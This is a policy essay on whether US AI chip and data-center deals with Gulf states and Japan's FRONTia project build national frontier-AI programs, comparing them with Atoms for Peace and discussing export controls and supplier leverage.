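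Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, has made one deal of each type. Amazon's cloud business will run the computing platform in a joint "AI Zone" costing over $5 billion, while HUMAIN builds and runs its own language models. Under a separate agreement with Nvidia, HUMAIN will own and operate the data centers itself. Saudi officials described these data centers as a sovereign asset for training national models. The first delivery was to be 18,000 chips, and the two companies hoped for hundreds of thousands over five years. As of October 2025, when Chavez wrote, nobody had disclosed an export license for even the first delivery.

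| Planned supply | Who runs the chips | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar, national share | QAI, presumably | Up to 100,000 through 2028 |
| Qatar, American share | American companies | Up to 200,000 through 2028 |
| UAE, national share (2025 plan) | G42 | 100,000 a year |
| UAE, American share (2025 plan) | American companies, sometimes in G42's buildings | 400,000 a year |
| Saudi Arabia, Nvidia agreement (2025 plan) | HUMAIN | 18,000 at first |

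National companies would therefore control a third of the chips in the Qatari deal and a fifth in the Emirati plan. Even these minority shares may be large enough to train a frontier model.

### How far 100,000 chips would go

Suppose each of QAI's 100,000 chips does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, an operation being a single addition or multiplication. (The peak speed of a current chip is higher, but chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for data and for one another.) Together they would do

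100,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁰ operations a second,

so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days.

The figure of 10²⁶ operations is realistic for a leading model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer.

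Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, which may be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post about the Anthropic figures, guesses that the largest Claude models took more than 10²⁶ operations. He also guesses that a bigger one, which Anthropic has put off until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. These are an outsider's estimates, but they give an idea of what a newcomer might have to match next year. The table uses the same assumed speed for every chip.

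| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (South Korea's planned purchase) | 116 days | 4.8 years |
| 18,000 (HUMAIN's first delivery) | 64 days | 2.6 years |
| 100,000 (QAI) | 12 days | 174 days |
| 300,000 (all of Qatar's) | 4 days | 58 days |

The assumption is a little unfair to South Korea, which has ordered a newer and faster chip than HUMAIN's.

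A newcomer would also need more operations than Anthropic to get the same result. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company thinks it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If QAI were a fifth as efficient as Anthropic, its 12-day run would take about two months, which is still practical.

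Nesov was answering a post that described the Anthropic figures as bad news for efforts to slow the spread of AI, because so many clusters would be big enough. For the seeding claim, the figures mean that a civilian chip deal can easily include the hardware for a frontier-scale training run. South Korea's government plans to buy only a tenth as many chips for its national frontier program as QAI may receive. The number of chips a country imports is therefore a poor guide to whether it has such a program.

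### Why enough chips for one run is not a program

The final training run follows a long series of experiments. Researchers train small models to compare designs, test different mixtures of data, and discard most of what they try. Some large runs also fail. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he thinks better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability.

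QAI would have enough computing power for many experiments. If the experiments took nine times as many operations as the final run, the whole project would need 10²⁷ operations, or 116 days on all 100,000 chips. In a full year, the chips could perform about 30 times as many operations as the final run needs.

But QAI is unlikely to have all of its chips free for research, because a company that has spent billions on hardware will want to use some of it to run models for paying customers. The chips will also arrive gradually, while the leading companies keep expanding. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, and that the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that doubling continued to the end of 2028, when the Qatari authorization runs out,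 the record would be about twelve times what it is now.

Small experiments can also give misleading results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in training methods help only in large runs, and do little in small ones or even make them worse. In his hypothetical example, a new design saves about a tenth of the computation in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A university team that tested the design on a few hundred chips might reasonably drop it, while a team with 100,000 chips could find out that it works. A large allocation therefore lets a country learn things that it can't learn on a small cluster, which is the best reason to think that chips by themselves help to build expertise.

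Chip and data-center deals don't supply the methods to test on the hardware. If better algorithms account for most of the recent progress, as Kaplan believes, a developer that knows them can manage with fewer chips, and one that doesn't can't make up the difference just by buying more. Good data is also scarce. South Korea's government has set aside about a sixth of its spending on the frontier project for training data. Very few people have run a frontier-scale training project from start to finish, so a new national company has to compete for them with their current employers.

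The placement of the chips also affects how useful they are for training. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Emirates are replacing the single Stargate campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. This should make little difference to inference, since separate sites can answer separate users. During training, however, the chips have to exchange updates constantly, which is harder over long distances. Developers can train one model across several sites, but this takes extra work, which would be especially difficult for a team with no experience.

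### What local staff learn from each job

Building a data center teaches people about power supply, cooling and construction on a tight schedule. G42's data-center subsidiary, Khazna, probably designed and built the physical part of Stargate UAE, so Emirati firms are getting plenty of this practice. The experience will help them build the next data center with less foreign involvement, but it won't teach them anything about training a model. A company could become very good at building data centers and still only rent them out to others.

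Operating a cluster is closer to what a national program needs. In a training run on tens of thousands of chips, some will fail every day. The operators have to detect the failures, replace the faulty parts and restart the run from the last saved copy of the model, quickly enough that thousands of healthy chips don't sit idle for hours. They also have to find out why a network link is slow and decide whose job runs next. People learn this mostly by doing it. HUMAIN's staff should learn it in the data centers they run themselves. G42's staff would learn much less of it where Microsoft operates the computing platform. G42 has also agreed to run its own applications on Microsoft's cloud, which teaches its engineers to use a cloud platform rather than operate one.

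Adapting an existing model teaches engineers to prepare data, adjust weights and judge whether the result is better. Most of this work needs few chips, so a country can learn it without a giant data center. Adaptation can also be more ambitious. Developers train a leading model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. A national team could download an open-weight base model and put all its effort into reinforcement learning. It would still depend on someone else's pretraining, but it would gain experience in one of the two stages.

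A team learns the most from pretraining a model from scratch. It has to collect and filter the text, choose the model's size and design, and decide how much of its compute to spend on each. It then tracks the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. According to Kaplan, researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A team that has done this several times knows roughly how the loss should fall, which is hard to learn from reading about other teams' runs. It can then stop a bad run in the first days instead of discovering the problem at the end.

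What the recipient learns depends heavily on how the deal divides the work. In Saudi Arabia's AI Zone, Amazon will operate the cluster while HUMAIN builds its own language models. HUMAIN's researchers could learn to pretrain a model there without anyone at HUMAIN learning to run the machines. HUMAIN would then have its own model, but would need either Amazon or the staff of its other data centers to run the machines for training a successor.

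### Trainees, new hires and people who leave

Under Atoms for Peace, American officials counted the foreigners they trained as well as the equipment they sent. The U.S. Department of Commerce announcement of the Qatari deal gives chip and dollar figures and mentions security requirements, but it does not mention courses, staff exchanges or hiring targets.

This is only weak evidence that Qataris will learn little, because a company would not normally describe its training plans in a press release about export permits, and a customer that spends billions can ask its supplier for courses. The Gulf states have more bargaining power than the countries that accepted American grants toward research reactors in the 1950s. The Emirates, for instance, have promised to match their own spending with investment in American data centers, according to the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Still, the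 case that these deals build expertise currently rests on who runs which machines, and a record of what people learned would be much more convincing.

The work histories of the people who design QAI's and HUMAIN's training runs would be better evidence. If several of them had first operated clusters for Microsoft or Amazon in the Gulf, that would support the seeding claim quite strongly. If most came straight from laboratories in California or Beijing, the companies would have hired their expertise rather than developed it through the deals. The chips would still have helped with recruitment, because few good researchers will move to a company that lacks the hardware to train models.

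A deal can also draw engineers away from the recipient's national company. An American operator in Abu Dhabi will want to hire the best local engineers, and it can offer them work on better models than the national company has. An Emirati engineer might only have to move to another building on the same campus to take such a job, whereas Yugoslavia's nuclear scientists had to leave the country to find similar work.

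American deals may also cut a country off from some other sources of expertise. Before these deals, Saudi Arabia was expanding joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime, and it had invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, as Winter-Levy reported in 2024. Chavez expected the American licenses to prohibit Chinese technology and personnel. Chinese engineers helped Kazakhstan build its national model, but a Gulf company under those terms couldn't hire such help, at least for work on its American chips. If American firms keep their own methods to themselves, the net effect on local expertise could be negative for a while.

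Recipients can also gain knowledge by stealing it. American supporters of tight export controls worry that a host government could use physical access to a data center to steal model weights, training data or details of algorithms. Winter-Levy mentions that Saudi agents obtained sensitive information from inside Twitter in 2014 and 2015. Local engineers might therefore officially learn almost nothing from a data center that American companies run, even if it is the most likely place for a frontier company's secrets to leak.

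### What a country could learn without a deal

A government can learn how training works from published papers, which describe the main model designs and many of the methods. It can also download open-weight models, inspect and retrain them, and study Apertus, the fully open Swiss model. None of this requires an agreement with a supplier, and engineers who already know this material would gain little from an introductory course.

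An AI deal probably adds less basic knowledge than Atoms for Peace did. In 1955 a student from a country without a reactor had few ways to learn reactor engineering outside that program, and none that included practice on the equipment. Today a student anywhere can train a small language model on a rented chip. But the open material on AI doesn't reach the frontier, much as the Argonne course covered only unclassified material.

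There is good evidence that the unpublished part is important. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." A company might exaggerate the value of its secrets, but Anthropic presumably thought these were worth protecting, because the redaction weakened an assessment it had invited.

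Chip deals give countries very little of this unpublished knowledge, at least on purpose. American companies have no reason to explain their best methods to a host that might become a competitor. The deals supplement the public literature with a place to practice at a scale that few universities could afford. As Davidson's argument suggests, a team with that much compute could rediscover some of the secret methods, though it would take time, and the leading companies would keep finding new ones.

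AI models may also become a source of expertise. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms. If he is right, a country with 100,000 chips and access to a leading model could get from the model some of the help it now needs from experienced researchers. Its progress would then depend less on human expertise and more on chips, so large chip allocations would matter more for the seeding claim than they do now. But the most useful model would probably belong to a foreign company, which could withdraw access.

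### Research reactors and bought electricity

Licensing a foreign chatbot is like buying electricity from a neighbor's nuclear plant. The country gets the benefit of the technology but learns nothing about running it. The data centers that American companies operate in Qatar and the Emirates are close to this, although the host also gains rent and construction experience. Such data centers account for two-thirds of the chips in the Qatari deal and four-fifths of those in the Emirati plan.

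One difference between hosted chips and imported electricity is that the host could seize the chips. Winter-Levy lists this among the fears of those who favor strict controls, and compares it with Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal. Iran likewise kept its research reactor when the Americans left. But a government that seized a data center would need people who could run it, and staff who had maintained only the cooling and power supply would have a lot to learn first.

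Adapting open-weight models resembles running a hospital department that buys its medical isotopes, in that the staff become expert users of a product they can't make. Some of them could go on to build models themselves, and doing large-scale reinforcement learning would give them much of the skill they need.

The closest equivalent to a research reactor is a cluster that a national company runs and uses to train its own models. HUMAIN's agreement with Nvidia fits best, since HUMAIN will operate the machines and Saudi officials have said the machines are for training. QAI's and G42's own chips could also fit, depending on how the companies use them. If QAI rents its 100,000 chips to foreign developers, its staff will learn how to keep a large cluster running but not how to train models on it.

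QAI could switch a cluster from renting to training much faster than a country could turn a civilian reactor to weapons use. India took almost eight years to get from the CIRUS agreement to a finished reprocessing plant. A company can make its switch as soon as its contracts allow, if it has a team able to plan the training run. QAI's hiring is therefore a better early sign of a national frontier program than the number of chips it receives.

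## Vendors of sovereign AI and the domestic groups they strengthen

Foreign help enlarged Homi Bhabha's department in India, and the department then pressed for more. For the part of premise 4 about domestic constituencies to hold in AI, a foreign deal must similarly enlarge a ministry, company or research institute that then asks for a bigger or more independent national program. Whether this happens should depend partly on what the vendor sells. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, earns more if many countries train their own models, whereas no reactor company stood to profit from a customer's bomb. OpenAI sells access to its own models, so it may lose a customer whenever a country succeeds in training its own.

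### What Nvidia and OpenAI offer governments

Nvidia has courted governments since 2019 through its AI Nations initiative. *Nvidia pitches national AI factories for governments* (Tarre, 2026) describes the five-part case for national AI strategies that the company published in July 2026. Nvidia advises governments to treat AI as an economic and security priority, prepare their workforces, train models on local data, support domestic AI companies, and create locally owned "AI factories", meaning data centers for training and running models.

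A government that took all this advice would create, almost on purpose, a constituency for the next round of funding. That constituency would include the engineers the government trained, the companies it subsidized and the data-center operator, which is often a state-owned telecom company or utility.

Most of Nvidia's own examples are more modest. In France, the finance ministry uses AI agents to search documents, and in Brazil, a public prosecutor's office uses AI for internal investigations. Neither project needs a national model. Only the Indian example, the company Sarvam, resembles the full strategy. Nvidia says Sarvam built its platform entirely on domestic infrastructure, with Nvidia chips, to serve India's 22 official languages.

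In December 2026 Nvidia released new open models at a conference in Washington under the slogan "own your own intelligence". *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) connects the launch with an American crackdown on chip smuggling to China, after which the price of renting chips in Asia fell. Martindale thinks Nvidia wants customers to run models locally instead. A country that downloads one of these models owns it in the sense that it can keep and adapt it, but it hasn't learned how to make the next one.

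OpenAI for Countries, which began in May 2025, is closer to a utility contract. OpenAI offered to help governments build domestic data centers, adapt ChatGPT to local needs and raise money for local start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-center venture. The United Arab Emirates signed up first, and projects in Norway, Britain and Germany followed the same year. In February 2026 OpenAI started an Indian version with the Tata Group, which is to provide data-center capacity.

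A host country can gain construction work, tax revenue and better public services from a deal with OpenAI. But OpenAI keeps the weights of its leading models, and the local partners earn money by hosting the models or reselling access to them. A data-center owner whose main tenant is OpenAI has little reason to ask its government for a competing national model.

### The American SI Exports Program

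In July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote complete packages of American AI abroad. The department launched the program that October, according to *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, by the law firm Baker Botts. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the next stages as slow and sometimes confused. Industry groups submitted 78 applications between April and June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026).

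On 16 November 2026 the department designated 33 of these packages. They are led by 19 companies, some of which lead more than one, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from what officials call a menu. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) lists the other support: priority meetings with foreign governments, faster reviews of export licenses and priority referrals for federal financing. Designation does not guarantee a license or a loan, and no foreign government has to buy a package.

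The program's rules favor buyers who keep depending on American technology. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires every package to include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51 percent of the company behind the model. Training for local workers is optional. Atoms for Peace, by contrast, made courses for foreigners a central part of its offer.

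A buyer of a whole package gets a foreign model along with the chips, so it has less need to train its own. Salesforce's package relies even more on foreign suppliers, since it runs on American cloud infrastructure.

Some exceptions could help a country that wants to develop its own AI. The Commerce Department can designate a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" to provide most of the hardware, or the AI model itself, in a package for its home country. A national developer could then sell its model to its own government with American diplomatic support. The department says it will allow this only in exceptional cases. The program's second phase, which opened on 30 November, may matter more, because companies can now apply for support on a single deal and supply only the parts that deal needs. A government could presumably buy just the chips and train its own model on them.

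It is hard to know how much the AI Exports Program adds. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The same doubt applies to American sales promotion in general. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026) credits government advocacy with $383 billion in deals of all kinds since January 2025, more than five times the total for the same period under the previous administration. Some of those customers would surely have bought American products without government advocacy.

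### Selling a model or the means to train one

Chinese companies sell much the same things. Huawei offers AI chips and cloud services, Alibaba runs data centers abroad, and several Chinese developers publish strong open-weight models. Some vendors also help build national models, as 01.AI did in Kazakhstan. Chinese suppliers have fewer advanced chips to spare than Nvidia, so for now their engineers and free models probably attract buyers more than their chips do.

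The table sorts these offers by what the buyer could do afterward without the vendor.

| Offer | What the buyer gets | What it could train without the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI for Countries | Local data centers and access to OpenAI's models | Very little, unless it also controls the chips |
| Full American SI package | Hardware, a model, security and applications | Depends on who runs the hardware |
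| Nvidia's or a Chinese company's open-weight model | Weights to run and change | Adapted versions |
| Foreign engineers to help build a national model | A model made for the country | A successor, if local staff learned enough |
| Chips for a national developer | Hardware the developer controls | Its own models, if it has the expertise |

The first two offers mainly create customers, while the last creates a national developer that has expensive hardware to keep in use and might ask for more. The best-documented recent case is in Japan.

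### Japan's FRONTia project

FRONTia is a Japanese government project to build multimodal foundation models, which are large general models that handle images and sound as well as text. The models are mainly for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines. On 30 June 2026, Noetra, a new private company, and AIST, a national research institute, won the public tender to run the project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Japan's Noetra consortium to build 140MW Rubin AI factory*. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda own most of Noetra, and 44 companies and organizations have invested in it in total.

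The industry ministry, METI, has committed up to 1 trillion yen, or about $6 billion, over five years. The first 387.3 billion yen comes from Japan's green transition bonds. According to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*, the government has locked in only the first two years, and the rest depends on annual reviews. IDC (2026), a market-research firm, calculates that the first 387.3 billion yen equals more than half of Japan's total spending on AI infrastructure in 2025.

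Nvidia will supply about 27,500 of its Rubin chips for a 140-megawatt data center, nearly three times as many as South Korea plans to buy for its own frontier project. Nobody has published the price, but Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per chip. At that price, the chips would cost about $1.5 billion, a quarter of the government's maximum contribution, before memory, networking and cooling.

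The sources disagree about who is buying the chips. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports that the government will buy them with public money and install them in Sakai, near Osaka. The Next Web notes that Nvidia's announcement instead described Noetra as establishing the facility. If Noetra owns the chips, its shareholders will have more say over what happens to the hardware when the project ends.

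Japanese engineers will do the most instructive work. Noetra will train the models with engineers on loan from its member companies, AIST, the AI developer Preferred Networks and others. AIST also connects the project to 13 universities and institutes, including Oxford and Cambridge. Nvidia provides the chips, the network and the data center design. The engineers on loan will presumably return to their employers, so dozens of companies could end up with people who have worked on a large training run.

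NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) gives Noetra's schedule. Research began in July 2026, using computers that Japanese providers already operate. The first models, for reasoning and Japanese-language work, are due in stages from the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. Construction of the new data center should start in April 2027, and the center should open in June 2028. Noetra wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio together by fiscal 2028, and one that understands physical space well enough to work in real environments by fiscal 2030.

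As a national frontier program, Noetra is strong on control and borderline on ambition. If Nvidia left, Noetra would still have its weights, and from 2028 it would have chips for training a successor. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, wants to give the world a third option besides American and Chinese AI. But The Next Web says Japan "is not trying to build a frontier lab", and the published plans mostly support that. NVIDIA (2026) says the data center will support models with around a trillion parameters as it expands, about a third as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3 has.

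The hardware would allow more. 27,500 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 42 days at the speed assumed earlier for the Gulf's chips, and Rubin chips are faster. The delay is a bigger problem, because at its recent pace the record for computing capacity in one data center would grow about tenfold between the July 2026 announcement and the opening in June 2028. For now, FRONTia is therefore a national model program just short of a frontier one, though it could become one if its backers asked for more money and a broader goal.

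### Who gains in Japan, and what they have asked for

Those backers are numerous and well connected. METI gets a flagship project, and NEDO, which funds the project, gets a much larger program to manage. AIST gains too, as IDC puts the new data center's theoretical performance at 30 or more times that of ABCI 3.0, the AI supercomputer AIST already runs. SoftBank owns part of Noetra and will also supply it with AI infrastructure.

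The launch event in Tokyo on 16 July offers some evidence that these groups want growth. GENIAC (2026), a METI program that had already subsidized Japanese model developers, published an account of the speeches. A METI official presented FRONTia as a way to build on GENIAC's achievements. NEDO's chairman, Tamotsu Saito, said that after two years of progress the pieces were falling into place, and "now is the time to step up our efforts". The speeches are roughly what one would expect from a constituency, with the agency that funded a successful modest program now favoring a bigger one.

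Still, these are speeches at a launch, where nobody was likely to call for restraint. And the government had chosen Noetra more than two weeks earlier, so the speeches can't have influenced that decision. Minutes or budget requests from 2025 would be much better evidence.

Expert advice and financial interest also overlap. Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, told the audience that physical AI was a battle Japan must not lose. The Matsuo Institute, a company linked to his university laboratory, has invested in Noetra. This is not improper, and it would be foolish for a government to ignore the country's leading AI researchers, but it recalls Bhabha's control of technical information in India. Noetra's investors also include NEC, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and Sakana AI, so many of the people best qualified to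 judge its progress work for its shareholders.

Japan has better safeguards than India had. The annual reviews are a check, at least on paper, and Noetra's industrial investors will notice if the models don't work in their factories. But the reviews also give Noetra a standing reason to lobby. Six days after the launch, Tamba called the venture a last chance for Japan to matter in the next wave of AI (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*). Tamba, who previously built language models at SoftBank, may well believe this, but the claim is also useful to Noetra while more than half of the promised money has yet to be paid out. A request from Noetra at a later review for more chips or a general-purpose frontier model would be the strongest evidence so far for the constituency mechanism in AI.

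Sakana AI has already moved toward independence. On 25 November 2026 it announced Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model made by further training one of Nvidia's open models. It beat an Nvidia model about four times its size on average test scores, according to 日本時事新聞's *サカナAI、300億パラメータの「Namazu Small」 4倍規模のNVIDIAモデルも試験平均で上回る* (2026). Days later, EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026) reported that Sakana was developing another model, Sawara, from scratch because it wanted control over the training data and methods.

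Sakana is a weaker example of seeding than it looks, even though it learned on a supplier's model and then decided to replace it. Former Google researchers founded the company, so much of its expertise came from their previous employer. It must also have planned Sawara well before Namazu Small came out. And building its own model is different from pressing the government to pay for one, though a company that has started pretraining has an obvious use for public money.

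### Customers who want more imports

A skeptic could argue that Nvidia merely met existing demand, and the order of events in Japan fits that reading. The government published its robotics strategy in March 2026, ran the tender for FRONTia, and chose Noetra in June, all before Nvidia announced the data center. At the launch, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi complained that "reliance on foreign AI" had caused difficulties for domestic developers. Her government expects 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI, including chips, by fiscal 2040, and FRONTia accounts for about 1 percent of that.

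The order of the announcements doesn't settle the matter. A purchase of 27,500 chips takes more than two weeks to arrange, so Noetra and Nvidia were presumably talking long before July. Nvidia had also been promoting the idea of sovereign AI to governments for years. At the launch its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Japan that it "should not outsource its national intellectual capital". His audience hardly needed persuading by then, but a ministry that wants a larger budget can strengthen its case by citing a famous foreigner who agrees with it.

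Clients of a foreign supplier may also lobby for more imports rather than more independence. In July the heads of Fujitsu, Kawasaki Heavy Industries, FANUC and Yaskawa committed their companies to building on Nvidia's platform, according to NVIDIA's *NVIDIA and Japan Bring Full-Stack AI and Robotics to Every Industry*. All four companies have invested in Noetra. SoftBank's parent company is one of the largest investors in OpenAI.

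RIKEN, the national institute that runs Japan's best-known supercomputer, Fugaku, has a long record of hardware independence. Fugaku uses processors that Fujitsu designed. Its successor, which Nvidia says should be running by 2030, will add Nvidia chips. RIKEN chose to import more of its hardware, probably because Nvidia's chips are better for AI.

These firms' positions are consistent because they want Japanese models on American chips, and a bigger national program would mean more of both. Nuclear power was different in an important way, because a country that wanted freedom from its supplier eventually needed its own fuel. In AI, a group can lobby for both more imports and a national model, and Nvidia would willingly support it. A program that relies on imported chips can still count as a national frontier program.

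The evidence for the constituency half of premise 4 is therefore mixed. Chip sales to national developers strengthen groups with a clear interest in expansion, and in Japan those groups include most of the relevant industry. But foreign supply didn't create these groups, since SoftBank, NEC and METI were powerful long before language models existed. There is also little evidence yet that they pushed the government beyond what it already wanted to do. Deals that sell only the use of a model support the premise even less, because they mainly strengthen resellers and landlords.

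### What reactor sales left behind

Governments also backed reactor vendors. The United States offered much more generous aid for India's Tarapur power station than a priority referral for financing. What vendors left behind varied a lot between countries.

Some buyers of reactor technology later competed with foreign suppliers. The French company Framatome started in 1958 with a license for a reactor design from the American firm Westinghouse, and by the early 1980s it no longer needed one. South Korea bought reactor technology from another American firm, Combustion Engineering, in 1987. In 2009 a Korean group beat French and American-Japanese competitors for a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. In both countries, civilian assistance led to an independent civilian industry, which may be a closer match for AI than the bomb is. But both governments had wanted a national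 reactor industry from the beginning, so the licenses did more to speed up their efforts than to prompt them.

Competition between vendors made the nuclear technology offered to Brazil more dangerous. West Germany won a large contract in 1975 by promising enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States refused to sell, along with up to eight power reactors. Brazil set up a state company, Nuclebrás, to carry out the deal, which gave the company a strong interest in defending it. But the engineers who later enriched uranium independently, in a secret program outside the agreement, worked mostly for the navy and a research institute in São Paulo.

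On that precedent, the push for a Japanese frontier model could come from outside the project that Nvidia supplies. Sakana already fits the pattern a little, because it invested in Noetra and is training Sawara on its own.

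## Supplier control as a restraint and as a reason to seek independence

Japan's FRONTia project, South Korea's frontier project and the Gulf's national AI companies all plan to use American chips, so the US government could in principle halt any of them by blocking sales. Premise 5 is that this power doesn't cancel the effect of assistance. The best argument against this premise is Miller's view that nuclear power programs held countries back from building weapons because foreigners could monitor the programs and cut off their fuel. Dependence on American chips would restrain a country in the same way if suppliers could see how it used them and if losing the supply would do enough damage to deter it.

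### What suppliers can see

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the Qatari deal of November 2026 has security conditions on physical and remote access to data centers and on the identity of customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, will monitor compliance. Earlier Gulf deals had similar conditions. The Emirati ambassador promised regular audits, third-party checks and oversight by both governments in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the Emirates.

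These measures should help officials find out where the chips are and who is using them, but they reveal much less about what the chips are computing. An American company that runs a data center could probably recognize a large training run, because thousands of chips stay busy together for weeks and constantly exchange data, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day. But QAI will presumably run its own 100,000 chips, and American officials would know only what it reported or what an auditor found.

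Even the location of chips can be hard to establish. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, is accused of buying Nvidia chips and rerouting them to China. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that American officials, with Singapore's help, checked the company's goods and documents on site in June 2025. Seventeen months later it was still under scrutiny in both countries. Sales records are also a poor guide to where chips are, since Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Inspections depend on governments helping one another, and *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports a complaint from Singapore's home affairs ministry that American agencies had done little to assist its own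 investigations.

On 16 November 2026 the US government announced a rule on remote access, which BIS (2026) says is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license.

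The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Even at the speed assumed earlier for the Gulf's newer chips, 760 chips would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The remote-access rule therefore applies to Chinese customers far below frontier scale. But it depends on where the customer is based, so it would require nothing if QAI used all its chips to train its own model.

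Detecting a national program also matters less for AI than it did for the bomb. Most governments that wanted nuclear weapons had to hide the work, and an inspector who exposed it could cause them serious trouble. National AI programs are usually public. South Korea published the budget for its frontier project. Saudi officials announced that HUMAIN's data centers would train national models, so an auditor who found a training run there would only confirm what they had already said.

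### Whether any deal limits training

No published condition in the Gulf deals appears to forbid or limit training frontier models. The announcement of the Qatari deal mentions only security. The July 2026 rule on the Emirates, Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets the Emirati government and approved companies receive chips without a license, but keeps the general American restrictions on dangerous uses and users. The full agreements may contain more conditions, but Saudi officials probably would not have advertised national models if the American terms ruled them out.

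The US government came closest to setting a limit in January 2025, with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It restricted the size of computing clusters, not their purpose. Most countries could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if they signed an agreement with Washington, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Cloud companies that met strict security standards could have exceeded the caps, but nobody could have built the largest clusters outside the United States and a small group of close allies. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced closed models.

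QAI's share of the Qatari deal alone would have filled the doubled national cap, even if its chips were no faster than H100s. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 regulation formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights.

The Emirates accepted much stricter terms for nuclear power. In its 2009 cooperation agreement with the United States, it gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory. If it broke that promise, the United States could end cooperation and demand the return of what it had supplied. The Emirates then bought four Korean reactors, which now produce about a quarter of its electricity from imported fuel. Nonproliferation specialists call the agreement's terms the "gold standard", though few other countries have accepted them, and Saudi Arabia refused for years.

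An equivalent AI agreement might let a country run and adapt any model it liked but forbid training runs above, say, 10²⁵ operations. This would be harder to enforce because training can use the same chips as inference, whereas enrichment needs a specialized plant that a reactor owner has no other reason to build. It would also be harder to negotiate. When the Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009, it had no enrichment program and could easily buy enriched fuel from abroad, but by 2025 it was already training its own Falcon models. Nvidia would also have good commercial reasons to oppose such a clause.

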